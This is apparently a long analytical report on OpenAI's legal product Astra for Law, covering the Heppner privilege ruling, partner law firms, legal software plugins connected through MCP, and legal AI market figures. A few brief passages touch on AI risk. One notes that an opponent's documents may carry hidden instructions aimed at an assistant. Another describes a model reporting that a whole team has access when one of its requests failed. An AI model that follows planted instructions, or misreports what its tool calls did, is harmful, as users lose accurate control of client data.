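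OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, and Wang approved the change in October. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved. In January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

This is the best argument for zero retention, because a company can't hand over records it never stored. The exemption for ChatGPT Enterprise is less reassuring because it reflected the court's needs in one copyright case. A judge in another case could order OpenAI, or the law firm itself, to preserve Enterprise chats.

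### What Heppner decided

The main ruling on AI and privilege concerned Bradley Heppner, a financial executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After receiving a grand jury subpoena, he used Anthropic's Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself, which his lawyers had not asked him to do. FBI agents later searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges.

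In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) held that prosecutors could read the documents. He believed he was the first judge in the country to decide the question. He found that Heppner's chats lacked at least two of the three elements of privilege, and perhaps all three.

Claude is not a lawyer, and Rakoff thought that was enough to defeat the claim. The chats were also not confidential, because Heppner had accepted a privacy policy that let Anthropic collect what he typed, train on it and disclose it to others, including regulators. Rakoff also cited the January ruling in the OpenAI copyright case, which found that users have no substantial privacy interest in conversations that they voluntarily give to a public platform and that the platform keeps in the normal course of business.

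He found the purpose of the chats a closer question. Heppner said he had wanted to prepare for talks with his lawyers, but he had acted on his own initiative, and Claude disclaims giving legal advice. Sharing the documents with his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged.

A footnote in the decision may matter more to ordinary clients. Heppner's lawyers argued that some of the documents contained information they had given him. Rakoff wrote that even if this information had been privileged, Heppner waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. If the tenant pastes her lawyer's advice into a free chatbot to ask what it means, she might lose protection for the advice itself. Lawyers would do well to warn their clients about this, whatever software the firm uses.

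Heppner also claimed work product protection, which covers material prepared for litigation and mainly protects a lawyer's thinking. Rakoff rejected the claim because Heppner had written the documents without his lawyers' direction and they did not reflect the lawyers' strategy at the time. Rakoff disagreed with *Shih v. Petal Card* (2021), in which another judge of the same court had protected material that a party prepared without a lawyer's direction.

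Civil cases may turn out differently, because the federal civil rules expressly protect documents that a party prepares for litigation, as well as those the party's lawyer prepares. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, also in February 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a self-represented plaintiff hand over her exchanges with ChatGPT.

Rakoff left open whether privilege could apply when a lawyer directs the client's use of AI. In that case, he wrote, Claude might arguably have functioned like a professional acting as the lawyer's agent. He pointed to *United States v. Kovel* (1961), in which an appeals court held that privilege could cover a client's communications with an accountant helping the client's lawyer. He did not have to decide whether the comparison works, or whether a business contract that forbids training and limits disclosure would make the chats confidential.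 The case also didn't involve a lawyer entering a client's information, which is the usual way to use Astra for Law.

### Whether a vendor's controls can protect privilege

Some lawyers think the ruling threatens business tools as well. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argued that its reasoning extends to some of those that let nonlawyers ask legal questions. A better contract with the vendor helps with confidentiality, but it can't make the software a lawyer. Shaw (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, emphasised that Rakoff treated the use of the AI tool as disclosure to a third party. A lawyer who uses AI carelessly might lose both the client's case and a malpractice suit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Client’s AI Chats Aren’t Privileged. What’s the Rule for Counsel?*

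This criticism became more relevant to Astra for Law in November, when OpenAI let companies' own legal departments request access. If a company also gives the product to its sales staff, a manager might ask it whether a contract allows the company to drop a customer. Because no lawyer took part, the customer may be able to obtain the chat in a later lawsuit. OpenAI's promises about training and human review would make little difference to whether the customer could obtain it.

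Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) replied that Rakoff applied the traditional rules to Heppner's situation and did not hold that using AI automatically waives privilege. Lawyers have kept privileged email on other companies' servers for years, and courts have generally not treated this alone as a waiver. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* suggested that *Kovel* may be the best available protection for AI work that a lawyer directs, as long as the direction is genuine and documented. Labelling a client's research "for counsel" afterwards won't be enough.

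GC AI, which sells a competing legal product, lists three conditions for the *Kovel* argument: the lawyer must retain the tool, the lawyer must supervise its use, and the vendor must be bound by contract to keep information confidential. Only the last depends on the vendor's terms, so the critics are right that OpenAI can't guarantee privilege.

But the Denver lawyer is in a much stronger position than Heppner was, because she would be using the tool herself, for a client, under a contract that limits what OpenAI can do with the data. Her notes and drafts for the lawsuit would probably also qualify as work product. A court that accepts that cloud email can stay privileged would have trouble explaining why the same message loses its protection when she uploads it to ChatGPT Enterprise. But no court whose rulings bind a Denver judge is known to have settled the point, so she has some reason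 to leave the $600 figure out of the upload, since a letter asking for the full $1,100 can be written without it.

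## The law firms that tested it and built on it

At the launch, OpenAI named five law firms that had worked with it to test and develop AI applications for lawyers, according to Reuters: Cooley, Latham & Watkins, Ropes & Gray, Sullivan & Cromwell and Wachtell Lipton. These firms are much larger than the Denver lawyer's and mostly advise companies and investors on large deals and lawsuits.

OpenAI's statement doesn't establish that the five firms use Astra for Law for their clients, or even that they all have it. News coverage tended to blur the difference between development partners and firms with early access. *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, with early access for select firms* (Lewallen, 2026) mentions early access in the headline and the development partners just below it, so readers could easily confuse the two groups.

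The development work is the only involvement that is public for all five firms. OpenAI did not name the firms in Trusted Access, its early-access programme. The five were probably included, judging by the fact that they were already testing OpenAI's legal tools. No public account describes any of them using Astra for Law on a client's matter.

The firms' tools may not depend on Astra for Law either. According to Riley, OpenAI engineers working inside individual firms built them on ChatGPT Enterprise. Astra for Law appears in ChatGPT as a separate model, "GPT-6 Astra Law", so a firm's tool could run on the general model.

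| Firm | Project with OpenAI | Who has spoken publicly about it | Legal work for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan & Cromwell | Agreement analyzer | John Savva | Microsoft partnership and computing deals |
| Ropes & Gray | Deal due diligence | Unclear | Unclear |
| Cooley | A tool with the firm's GO name | Unclear | A joint venture and an acquisition |
| Latham & Watkins | Permissions, information barriers and client instructions | Unclear | Several transactions |
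| Wachtell Lipton | Unclear | Unclear | Fundraising and litigation |

### What the firms built

Sullivan & Cromwell's agreement analyzer is the best documented of these projects. When a lawyer reviews the draft of a new deal, the tool brings in the firm's negotiating playbooks and selected precedents (contracts from earlier deals), then proposes redlines (marked changes to the text).

Suppose the firm's client is buying a company, and the seller's draft limits compensation for hidden debts to 5% of the price. The playbook might tell lawyers to ask for 15% and settle for 10%. If the same seller accepted 12% in a similar deal last year, the buyer has good reason to hold out for more than 10%. A tool that had only the playbook wouldn't find that earlier deal.

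Precedents also create a confidentiality risk. Public companies often have to publish their merger agreements, but the terms of a private deal may be another client's secret. The firm therefore has to choose carefully which old contracts the tool can access.

Sullivan & Cromwell announced the tool on its website. The site also lists a Bloomberg Law interview with Savva about the tool, dated 1 October.

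Ropes & Gray worked on a tool for due diligence, the investigation of a company before someone buys it. Lawyers might have to read thousands of contracts to find those that a customer or lender can cancel if the company changes hands. AI could save them a lot of time, but one missed contract could cost the buyer more than the whole review. It is unclear which parts of this work the tool does.

Cooley's tool shares a name with Cooley GO, a collection of legal resources for startups that the firm launched in 2014. It is unclear what the tool does or whether startups can use it themselves.

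Latham worked on the access controls described earlier. Every large firm needs such controls, so other firms could benefit more directly from this work than from a tool built around Sullivan & Cromwell's playbooks. Nothing is public about what Wachtell tested or built.

None of the five has a published result that would help another firm decide whether to copy it. For the agreement analyzer, a useful result would be the share of proposed changes that partners accepted and the number of important problems the tool missed.

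### Most of the firms also represent OpenAI

OpenAI is a client of at least four of the five firms. Sullivan & Cromwell advised it on its partnership with Microsoft and on a $38 billion computing deal with Amazon's cloud business. Cooley's *OpenAI Forms New Joint Venture, OpenAI Deployment Company, and Acquires Tomoro* (2026) describes the firm's work on a venture that helps organisations build and deploy AI systems. Latham has handled several transactions for OpenAI, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Expands Roster of Top Law Firms for High-stakes Lawsuits, Deals*.

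Wachtell has especially close ties to OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Turns to Wachtell for Latest Fundraising Round* (2026) called the firm OpenAI's longtime outside counsel and reported that it had helped the company raise $122 billion. Wachtell was also defending OpenAI against a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

The firms' involvement is weak evidence that they compared OpenAI's tools with its rivals' and preferred them. OpenAI could reasonably choose to test a legal product with lawyers it already trusts, and a firm that earns fees from OpenAI has a reason to help when asked and to keep any complaints private. A recommendation from a firm that OpenAI doesn't pay would be more useful to a buyer.

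The ties can also raise questions about confidentiality. Sullivan & Cromwell advised xAI on its $250 billion sale to SpaceX in February 2026, after xAI had sued OpenAI twice. There is no sign that the firm put xAI's documents into ChatGPT, which would have placed them on the servers of a company xAI was suing. OpenAI's contract might forbid it to look at such documents, but many clients in that position would still refuse to have them uploaded, and the firm's software would have to exclude them.

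### An AI error at Sullivan & Cromwell

The Legal AI Index's *Sullivan & Cromwell* records that the firm, one of the five, had an AI "hallucination incident" in April 2026 involving an emergency motion in a bankruptcy case. It is unclear which software caused it or whether the other four firms have had similar problems.

The incident shows that a firm with ample money and staff can still let AI errors through. Using AI for an emergency motion is particularly risky because lawyers are rushing to file and have less time to check the sources. The incident isn't evidence about Astra for Law, since it came five months before OpenAI launched the product. The agreement analyzer also works on contracts rather than court papers.

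### What each side gains and who owns the result

The firms give OpenAI feedback that it would struggle to get from a benchmark. An experienced deal lawyer can say that a proposed clause is legally correct but no seller would accept it. The firms' names also help OpenAI sell to other firms, which may assume that Sullivan & Cromwell or Wachtell carefully examined the risks.

The firms get help from OpenAI's engineers and early use of new software. Taylor (2026), in *OpenAI introduces law-specific AI tool, Astra for Law*, reported that firms can also build the product around their own precedents, methods and standards. In return, they give up lawyers' time that they could bill to clients, and they have to retest their tools whenever the underlying model changes.

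Other firms have made similar arrangements. Global Legal Post's *Willkie Farr partners with OpenAI to accelerate development of proprietary tech* described OpenAI's partnership with Willkie Works, the New York firm's AI and innovation unit. Willkie's programmers would use Codex to build the firm's own platforms. Willkie would probably have more control over the code than a firm that relies on OpenAI's engineers, but would also have to do more of the work itself.

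It is unclear who owns the tools that OpenAI's engineers built at the five firms. A firm almost certainly keeps its own playbooks and precedents. It is harder to say who owns the code that searches those precedents and turns them into redlines, because OpenAI's engineers may have written much of it. A contract could give that code to the firm or let OpenAI reuse it elsewhere. A firm that can't take the code with it will find it harder to move to Claude or Gemini. Written instructions, such as those in a skill, are much easier to move.

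A firm might also worry that its know-how will reach competitors. This is unlikely to happen through the model, since OpenAI doesn't train on ChatGPT Enterprise data by default, and more likely to happen through the engineers OpenAI sends into firms. A contract can forbid them to disclose that a firm settles for 10%, but an engineer who learns that lawyers want to see the old contract beside each proposed change will remember it at the next firm. OpenAI can turn many such lessons into general features, which is partly why it sends the engineers.

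Firms sometimes share their know-how deliberately. Legal IT Insider's *A&O Shearman partners with Harvey to launch practice-based workflow tools* described agents that draw on what the firm's senior lawyers know about antitrust filings, cybersecurity, fund formation and loan review. A&O Shearman planned to use the agents itself and sell them to clients and other law firms. Nine of the plugins launched with Astra for Law, containing 47 skills in total, also came from lawyers and legal engineers rather than software vendors.

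Selling know-how can make sense when competitors would soon work out the same method themselves, because the firm earns something from it first and clients still pay for judgement on the hard points. Selling makes less sense for information that competitors can't easily reproduce, such as what hundreds of past counterparties accepted in private negotiations.

### Latham with Harvey, Kirkland with Palantir

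These firms also worked with suppliers other than OpenAI. Latham & Watkins (2026) announced on 27 October that it would develop a fund formation product with Harvey.

Fund formation is the legal work of setting up an investment fund and bringing in its investors. It suits software because so much of it involves tracking small differences in investors' terms. An investor may negotiate a side letter, a private agreement that changes the fund's standard terms for that investor. If a private equity fund has 200 investors and each has a side letter with 15 special terms, the lawyers have 3,000 terms to track. Giving one investor a lower fee may also entitle others to ask for it.

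Rene Mendoza, Latham's chief information officer, described the planned tool as "a separate product within the Harvey suite". *Latham teams up with Harvey to develop AI fund formation tools* (Lewallen, 2026) reports that the tool will combine agents, project management, document analysis and process automation. Latham's lawyers will work on it with Harvey's engineers, and Harvey and Latham may later market it to other firms. Harvey's customers could then choose between methods from Latham and A&O Shearman, which compete for the same clients.

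Lewallen (2026), in *Harvey held preliminary meetings with Latham advisors over potential listing*, reported in November that Harvey had talked to Latham about going public. Latham could end up as Harvey's customer, development partner and legal adviser at once, much as it already advises OpenAI and helps develop OpenAI's legal tools.

Kirkland & Ellis, one of Latham's main rivals, had started similar work in June with Palantir, a data-analysis company. Their platform uses Palantir's AI software to make Kirkland's accumulated knowledge available across the firm and to support private equity clients throughout their fundraising, according to Mergers & Acquisitions' *Palantir Technologies Launches Fund Formation Platform with Kirkland & Ellis* (2026).

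*Kontroversiella AI-bolaget får stort uppdrag i finansbranschen* (Stenlund, 2026) reported that the agreement runs for several years and is part of a wider investment in Kirkland's own AI technology. LawFuel's *BigLaw’s AI Arms Race* (2026) put that investment at $500 million, more than twelve times what Thomson Reuters spent to create its Thomson model, though the two figures probably cover very different things. It is unclear how much of Kirkland's money will go to Palantir.

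Kirkland seems to want technology that its competitors can't buy, while Latham is willing to let Harvey sell competitors the technology that Latham helps build. Kirkland's approach is more expensive and leaves it with more to maintain, but it could be worthwhile if Kirkland's knowledge of past funds is better than other firms'. Latham's approach costs less, but its lead may not last long if the product goes on general sale.

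Cooley and Sullivan & Cromwell also had other suppliers. In June, Cooley launched GO Lab, which uses Legora's software, for startups backed by the investor Y Combinator (Cooley, 2026). Cooley's *Law Firms Are Building Their Own AI Tools. Should They Share Them?* (2026) describes GO Lab as an AI workspace that helps founders as they build their companies. Sullivan & Cromwell has AIDA, an assistant for searching evidence, which it built with LAER AI. A firm with several suppliers can use whichever product is best for a task, but it has to check each supplier's security and teach its lawyers several systems.

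### Gilbert + Tobin's wider use of ChatGPT

The most detailed public account of a law firm using OpenAI's products is OpenAI's customer story about Gilbert + Tobin, a leading Australian corporate firm. It is not an Astra for Law case, since the story is dated 1 September and OpenAI launched Astra for Law on 17 September. Taylor also reported a week after the launch that the product was available in the United States, with other countries to follow.

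Gilbert + Tobin introduced ChatGPT Enterprise first to its operations teams, then to departments such as marketing, finance and recruitment, and to parts of its legal practice. It set rules on what staff could enter and how they should review the output, and moved to a version that stores data in Australia. The firm set no usage targets. Its chief executive, Sam Nickless, told staff that "AI is not cheating" and showed them examples from his own work.

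In June 2026, 87% of the firm's enabled ChatGPT accounts were active, more than twice its usual rate for new tools. That is high for office software, but the figure excludes staff without enabled accounts, and it is unclear how often someone had to use ChatGPT to count as active.

The firm reported that one recruitment research job fell from about four hours to 20 minutes. It also said Codex prepared audit reports covering 300 entities, which saved a full day of manual work, and checked and renamed 1,100 files, which would previously have taken days.

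Gilbert + Tobin also used Codex to help build a system for selected checks on conflicts of interest, clients' identities and money laundering. These checks used to take three to eight hours and now take five minutes. A person still reviews and signs off each report, and the five minutes may not include that. The time saved doesn't measure accuracy, which matters more here because a missed conflict can force a firm to drop a client. The firm's system suggests that Perspective AI, a software vendor, exaggerated when it claimed in 2026 that conflict checks everywhere still ran on PDFs and questionnaires.

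All these figures come from OpenAI's own publicity and describe selected tasks, so they are a poor guide to savings across the firm. They also mostly concern running the business. Gilbert + Tobin's lawyers use ChatGPT for operational work and rely on other approved platforms, including Harvey, for legal tasks. OpenAI built Astra for Law to compete for those legal tasks, but the product's index would need to cover Australian law before it could replace much of what the firm's lawyers use for research.

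## Legal software vendors connect to ChatGPT, from 18 September 2026

Most law firms keep their files in other companies' software, and few would move them to ChatGPT. OpenAI therefore launched Astra for Law with 26 plugins from legal software companies, but named only four of the vendors. Ambrogi asked OpenAI for the full list and got no answer. Vendors began emailing him almost as soon as he published his first story on the launch, and on 18 September he listed 12 more plugins.

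UniCourt announced a legal research plugin the same day, which brings the known total to 17. OpenAI also launched nine plugins by lawyers and legal engineers, which would bring the total to 26. But Ambrogi described all 26 as coming from vendors, so the match may be a coincidence.

### The 17 known plugins

| Function | Plugin | What it lets ChatGPT do | Also connects to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal sources | CourtListener | Search opinions and federal filings, check citations | Claude, Gemini |
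| Legal sources | Descrybe | Look up US primary law | Claude |
| Legal sources | UniCourt | Legal research | Unclear |
| Legal sources | Vincent, from Clio | Use Clio's legal content and case details (in Codex) | Perplexity, announced in June |
| Legal sources | Thomson Reuters | Unclear | Claude, Gemini |
| Documents and firm knowledge | iManage | Search, read, file and save documents | Claude, Gemini |
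| Documents and firm knowledge | NetDocuments | Find and use stored documents | Claude |
| Documents and firm knowledge | DeepJudge | Search a firm's internal documents | CoCounsel |
| Documents and firm knowledge | Litera | Answer questions about a firm's experience, relationships and people | Unclear |
| Evidence | Relativity | Set up workspaces, organise case data, manage operations | Claude, Gemini, Copilot |
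| Evidence | Everlaw | Search and analyse evidence | Claude |
| Contracts | Ironclad | Search contracts and the steps for approving them | Claude |
| Firm operations | Intapp Celeste | Search, create and update records | Unclear |
| Firm operations | Laurel | Retrieve time entries and activities | Unclear |
| Legal AI platforms | Harvey | Unclear | Claude, Gemini |
| Legal AI platforms | Legora | Unclear | Unclear |
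| Legal help for the public | LegalZoom | Answer questions and find resources | Unclear |

At least nine of these vendors were already part of Anthropic's May release for Claude, according to the e-discovery company HaystackID. At least five also connect to Google's Gemini, including iManage, which announced its connection in August (Legal Futures, *iManage accelerates enterprise AI transformation with Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise for Legal*, 2026). The plugins therefore did more to help ChatGPT catch up with Claude than to distinguish it from competitors.

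OpenAI's index already contains CourtListener's opinions, so the legal research plugins are most useful for what the index lacks. Descrybe's *ChatGPT Legal Research Plugins for Lawyers* says such a plugin should verify quotations, review how later courts treated a case and return sources that the lawyer can inspect. Descrybe sells such a plugin, so it has an interest in those criteria, but the Denver lawyer does need to check whether her 2019 decision is still good law. Clio's Vincent can also do citator analysis. Clio (2026) promised that feature for its Perplexity connector, but it is unclear whether the Codex plugin includes it.

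Some of the document plugins also overlap. According to Thomson Reuters (2026), DeepJudge searches iManage, NetDocuments, SharePoint, network drives and other stores together. A firm with files in several places might therefore prefer it to a separate plugin for each. Litera's plugin is more useful for finding a colleague who has handled a similar case.

The operations plugins handle the business side of a firm. Allens' *AI and the legal profession* (2026) groups Intapp and Laurel with software for managing cases, tracking work and recording time. Before billing the tenant, her lawyer could ask ChatGPT to retrieve her time entries from Laurel.

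### How a plugin call works

On 17 September, Relativity, whose software stores and analyses evidence, announced a ChatGPT connection that uses MCP (Relativity, 2026). It had renamed its RelativityOne platform Relativity aiR a day earlier, and its instructions still use both names (Relativity, 2026).

Suppose the Denver landlord owns 3,000 apartments and hundreds of former tenants sue over their deposits. The landlord's law firm collects 400,000 emails, and its Relativity administrator asks ChatGPT to create a workspace for them. A Relativity workspace holds one case's documents and has its own users and settings. This example is based on Relativity's detailed instructions for Claude and Microsoft Copilot, on the assumption that ChatGPT works in much the same way.

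Relativity's support staff must first turn on the connection for the firm, and the IT department may have to approve the plugin. The administrator then enters the address of the firm's Relativity system and signs in on Relativity's own page. Relativity's *Anthropic Claude* shows that the connection uses OAuth, a standard way for one program to get access to another without seeing the user's password. ChatGPT instead receives a token that represents the administrator's account.

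The token gives ChatGPT no more access than the user has. For Relativity, that access is still broad, because Relativity's *Microsoft Copilot* requires the user to be a system administrator. An ordinary lawyer on the case couldn't use the connection.

ChatGPT also receives Relativity's list of tools. The administrator might write, "Create a workspace for the deposit lawsuit from our standard template and give the property litigation group access." The model chooses the tools and fills in the details. It has to call the tools in the right order, because Relativity needs a client before it can create a matter (its record of the case) and a matter before it can create a workspace. Wehbi explains in *Making Administration Conversational with the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that an administrator can start this sequence with one prompt.

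Relativity's server carries out each request under her identity and sends back a result, such as the new workspace's name or an error message. The model reads it, makes the next request and finally writes her a summary. The summary can be wrong even if Relativity worked correctly. For example, the model might report that the whole team has access when one of its requests failed, so she should check the workspace before telling anyone to start.

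The same process can answer questions. One of Wehbi's examples is a report listing every user associated with a client, the workspaces each user can open and the groups that give them that access. He says compiling this by hand can feel like half a day of clicking. A firm could use the report to find gaps in its information barriers.

### Reading records and changing them

Relativity distinguishes tools that only retrieve information from tools that create, edit or delete it. It says changes made with tools that can alter information are permanent, and its audit log records them under the user's name. If the model initiated the deletion of a workspace, the log would help the firm trace what happened, but the administrator using the model would have to answer for it.

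Relativity's server can prevent some of these accidents by asking the user to confirm a change before making it, but only if the AI assistant supports this. In the versions that Relativity's instructions cover, Claude Code and Microsoft's Copilot Cowork support it, while the ordinary Claude app and Claude Cowork make the change immediately. Copilot Chat doesn't ask for confirmation either, but it can't make changes.

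It is unclear whether ChatGPT asks for confirmation before changing data through Relativity's plugin. *Client recipes*, a setup guide from the small software company Stable Baseline, says ChatGPT asks before every action that changes data through a custom connector, but a plugin from OpenAI's directory may behave differently. A firm can find out by asking ChatGPT to rename a test workspace.

Other vendors made different choices:

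- Casepoint, which sells e-discovery software, offers a strictly read-only connector for Claude and ChatGPT. The user sees the permissions when she signs in and can revoke them at any time.
- iManage advertises filing documents and saving new versions from ChatGPT, but iManage's *Adding MCP connectors for ChatGPT* says that only the reading tools are on by default. A firm that enables the rest still has some protection, because iManage keeps the original when ChatGPT saves a new version.
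- CourtListener's connector for Claude can set up alerts for new opinions or filings, according to Anthropic's *CourtListener*. A mistaken alert is only a nuisance.
- Intapp's plugin can create and update a firm's business records, where a mistake could be harder to notice than a bad sentence in a draft.

Most firms would do well to start by giving ChatGPT read-only access, though this still risks exposing client data. Many useful jobs, such as finding an old lease or listing who can open a case, don't require ChatGPT to change anything.

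### Plugins and products built on Astra for Law

A firm doesn't need Astra for Law to use these plugins. According to Legal Futures' *iManage to deliver governed AI-powered knowledge work in ChatGPT Enterprise* (2026), iManage's plugin works with the models available in ChatGPT Enterprise. A firm that OpenAI had not selected for Trusted Access could therefore connect its documents to the general GPT-6 Astra.

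With Harvey's plugin, a lawyer works in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's model calls Harvey when needed. Products built on Astra for Law work the other way round. If Harvey builds one, the lawyer works in Harvey, which sends her question to OpenAI's model. Harvey can then add its own sources and instructions, decide how the answer looks, and send some of the work to Claude or Gemini.

In September OpenAI promised Harvey, Legora and other API customers that they could build products on Astra for Law. It is unclear whether Harvey or Legora had released such a product by early December. Harvey uses GPT-6 Astra in its software, but that is the general model.

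Many of the plugins were available at or soon after launch. Everlaw (2026) said on 17 September that customers could use its plugin immediately, and Clio said the same of Vincent in Codex. By 18 September, CourtListener, DeepJudge, Intapp, Ironclad, Laurel and LegalZoom had pages on OpenAI's website, though a page doesn't prove that the plugin was working. In the headline of its 21 September announcement, iManage promised "to deliver" its plugin, and its setup guide now includes instructions for installing it from ChatGPT's directory. Relativity's *The Model Context Protocol* describes the company's connection as available now to customers who ask for it.

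Other software companies have since connected to ChatGPT. On 20 November, Arctera announced an MCP connection that lets employees use their organisation's information in ChatGPT while keeping the organisation's compliance controls, according to IT Business Net's *Arctera Makes Enterprise Information Accessible Through ChatGPT Without Compromising Governance* (2026).

### Why vendors connect to a competitor

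Vendors connected mainly because their customers were already using AI assistants. Neil Araujo, iManage's chief executive, said customers want to choose their own AI tools without weakening the controls on their most important documents. If iManage refused to connect, a lawyer could still download a lease and upload it to ChatGPT, leaving a copy outside iManage's permissions and version history. Everlaw promotes its plugin as a way to avoid duplicating files in another system.

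MCP also makes each further connection easier to add. When Wehbi described Relativity's connector, it supported Claude and Gemini, and offered fewer features for Copilot. Relativity later added ChatGPT.

But vendors lose some control over how lawyers use their products. A lawyer who finds a document through ChatGPT may never see the vendor's warnings, related results or new features. If a firm installs both CourtListener and Descrybe, OpenAI's model may decide which one to search. If lawyers rarely open the vendor's software, the firm may question how many subscriptions it needs.

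Relativity limited this risk by keeping evidence review inside its own platform. Wehbi wrote that Claude or Gemini "won't code documents for you", meaning they won't mark documents as relevant or privileged. He said that connecting AI assistants directly to legal platforms can be risky without careful governance, and that most users get the smoothest and most secure experience inside Relativity. His concern about risk is reasonable, since an opponent's documents may contain hidden instructions. The limit also protects Relativity's own AI review tools from competition, though Wehbi expects the connector to do more over time.

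Everlaw's plugin, by contrast, lets lawyers search and analyse the evidence itself. Everlaw contrasted this with limiting AI to "administrative or surface-level functions". It didn't name Relativity, but the description fits the ChatGPT connection Relativity announced the same day. The landlord's lawyers would get more from Everlaw's plugin because they could ask which managers discussed repainting charges and open the emails behind the answer. Everlaw is taking a bigger commercial risk, since lawyers who do their analysis in ChatGPT may have less use for Everlaw's own AI tools.

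Some vendors are also trying to keep lawyers working in the vendors' own software. In August, Clio (2026) put Vincent inside Clio Operate, its case-management system for large firms, and complained that most legal AI still worked outside such systems. Less than a month later, Clio offered Vincent in Codex. According to Legal Tech Monitor, Trellis connected to Claude in May and released its own chat tool alongside its ChatGPT plugin in August.

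Model makers present these arrangements as good for everyone. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Deeper Into Legal Work With Claude Updates*, Anthropic's associate general counsel, Mark Pike, called the company's links with vendors "a better together story". Legal IT Insider's *Claude for Legal* used a more accurate word, "coopetition", meaning a mixture of cooperation and competition. OpenAI's enthusiasm was rather generic, as Boehmig's statements for iManage and Everlaw were the same apart from the company's name.

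Vendors that hold a firm's records are in the strongest position. Moving years of documents out of iManage is slow and risky, so a firm is likely to keep paying for iManage whichever assistant its lawyers prefer. Connecting to several assistants may help iManage, because a firm can then switch from ChatGPT to Claude without moving its files.

Harvey and Legora have more to lose, because a lawyer using their plugins already has access to OpenAI's model. She has little reason to use Harvey's unless its sources or methods produce noticeably better work.

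## The legal AI market, September to December 2026

Harvey and Legora were both growing very quickly when OpenAI launched Astra for Law. In the eleven weeks that followed, Legora raised $550 million, legal publishers extended their own AI tools, and at least 17 software vendors connected to ChatGPT. Only the connections to ChatGPT clearly resulted from the launch.

### Revenue, customers and valuations

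Both companies report annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of the subscriptions customers hold at a given moment. At a fast-growing company, this figure exceeds the past year's sales, and it doesn't measure profit. A startup's valuation is the price of the whole company implied by what investors pay for part of it.

| Date | Company | Annual recurring revenue | Latest valuation | Customers |
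|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Harvey | $195 million | $8 billion | Unclear |
| End of 2025 | Legora | About $50 million | $1.8 billion | Unclear |
| March 2026 | Harvey | More than $200 million | $11 billion | 1,300 |
| April 2026 | Legora | More than $100 million | $5.6 billion | More than 1,000 |
| 9 September 2026 | Harvey | More than $400 million | $15.5 billion | More than 3,000 |
| September 2026 | Legora | More than $200 million | $5.6 billion | 2,100 |
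| 21 October 2026 | Legora | More than $200 million | $8.8 billion | More than 2,400 |

The 2025 revenue figures are estimates from *$100M/year Harvey for the rest of the world* by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Bloomberg Law's *Legal AI Startup Harvey Raises Funds at $11 Billion Valuation* (2026) gives Harvey's two earlier valuations, and Newcomer's *Harvey & Legora in a Land-Grab Race for Dominance of Legal AI* gives Harvey's revenue in March.

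Harvey announced $550 million in new funding eight days before OpenAI's launch. Harvey (2026) and Latham & Watkins both gave the valuation as $15.5 billion. Latham advised Harvey on the deal and was also working with OpenAI on access controls for law firms. Stanciuc (2026), in *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation*, put the valuation slightly higher and reported customer growth since March. Harvey's revenue was rising fast even over a few weeks. Dina (2026), in *Harvey raises at a $15.5bn valuation*, had put revenue at $350 million on 7 August.

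Harvey served 80% of the 100 highest-grossing US law firms but only 20% of the Fortune 500, according to its co-founder's figures in LawSites' *Harvey raises another $550M at a $15.5B valuation* (2026). With few of the largest firms left to win, Harvey would have to get much of its future growth from companies' legal departments or from selling more to existing customers. OpenAI opened Astra for Law to legal departments in November.

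Legora started later than Harvey and is smaller. Legora (2026) announced on 2 April that it had passed $100 million in recurring revenue, and Sacra's *Legora* estimates that it passed $200 million in September. *Swedish legal AI firm Legora raises $550M led by Atreides* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that more than half of the 50 highest-grossing US law firms are now customers. If Harvey serves 80 of the top 100, it must serve at least 30 of the top 50, so at least six of those 50 firms use both products.

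Harvey's annual revenue per customer fell from about $154,000 in March to about $133,000 in September, probably because its newer customers are smaller or are starting with fewer users. Legora's was about $95,000 in September.

Harvey's investors were paying mainly for growth, at a valuation of about 39 times its recurring revenue. The case-management company Clio had about $500 million in recurring revenue in April, more than Harvey had in September, but its latest valuation was only $5 billion. Harvey's valuation depended on several more years of fast growth, so OpenAI could hurt Harvey's investors by slowing that growth, even if Harvey kept all its existing customers.

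### How OpenAI can supply its competitors

Harvey pays OpenAI for the tokens when it sends a lawyer's question to GPT-6 Astra, but if the lawyer asks ChatGPT instead, her firm pays OpenAI for the whole product.

A hypothetical example shows why OpenAI might want to sell directly to law firms. Suppose a firm pays Harvey $133,000 a year, Harvey spends a fifth of that on models, and half of that spending goes to OpenAI. OpenAI receives $13,300. If the firm switched to ChatGPT at a third of Harvey's price, OpenAI would receive about $44,000, more than three times as much. But OpenAI would also have to train the lawyers and answer their complaints, which Harvey does now.

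But pushing Harvey too hard would be risky for OpenAI. Harvey can send the same question to Claude or Gemini, and OpenAI would then lose the $13,300 without gaining the firm as a customer. Because OpenAI supplies both lawyers and the platforms that serve them, it earns something whichever product a firm prefers. Its startup fund was also Harvey's first investor, so OpenAI may benefit from Harvey's rising valuation if the fund has kept its stake.

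### Why model makers might absorb the platforms

Critics call companies like Harvey "wrappers", meaning that they add little to someone else's model. Months before OpenAI had a legal product, Newcomer wrote that Harvey and Legora faced the threat of Claude and ChatGPT taking over their businesses.

The argument starts from the fact that the platforms are no longer clearly better than general models at legal reasoning. OpenAI has since added a law library and legal instructions, two of the obvious things for a platform to add.

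Sacra lists cheap, widely available models as a risk for Legora because rivals could use them to build similar products quickly. Cheaper models would also lower Legora's costs, since it buys models. They would hurt Legora most if customers expected it to pass on all of the savings or bought models directly.

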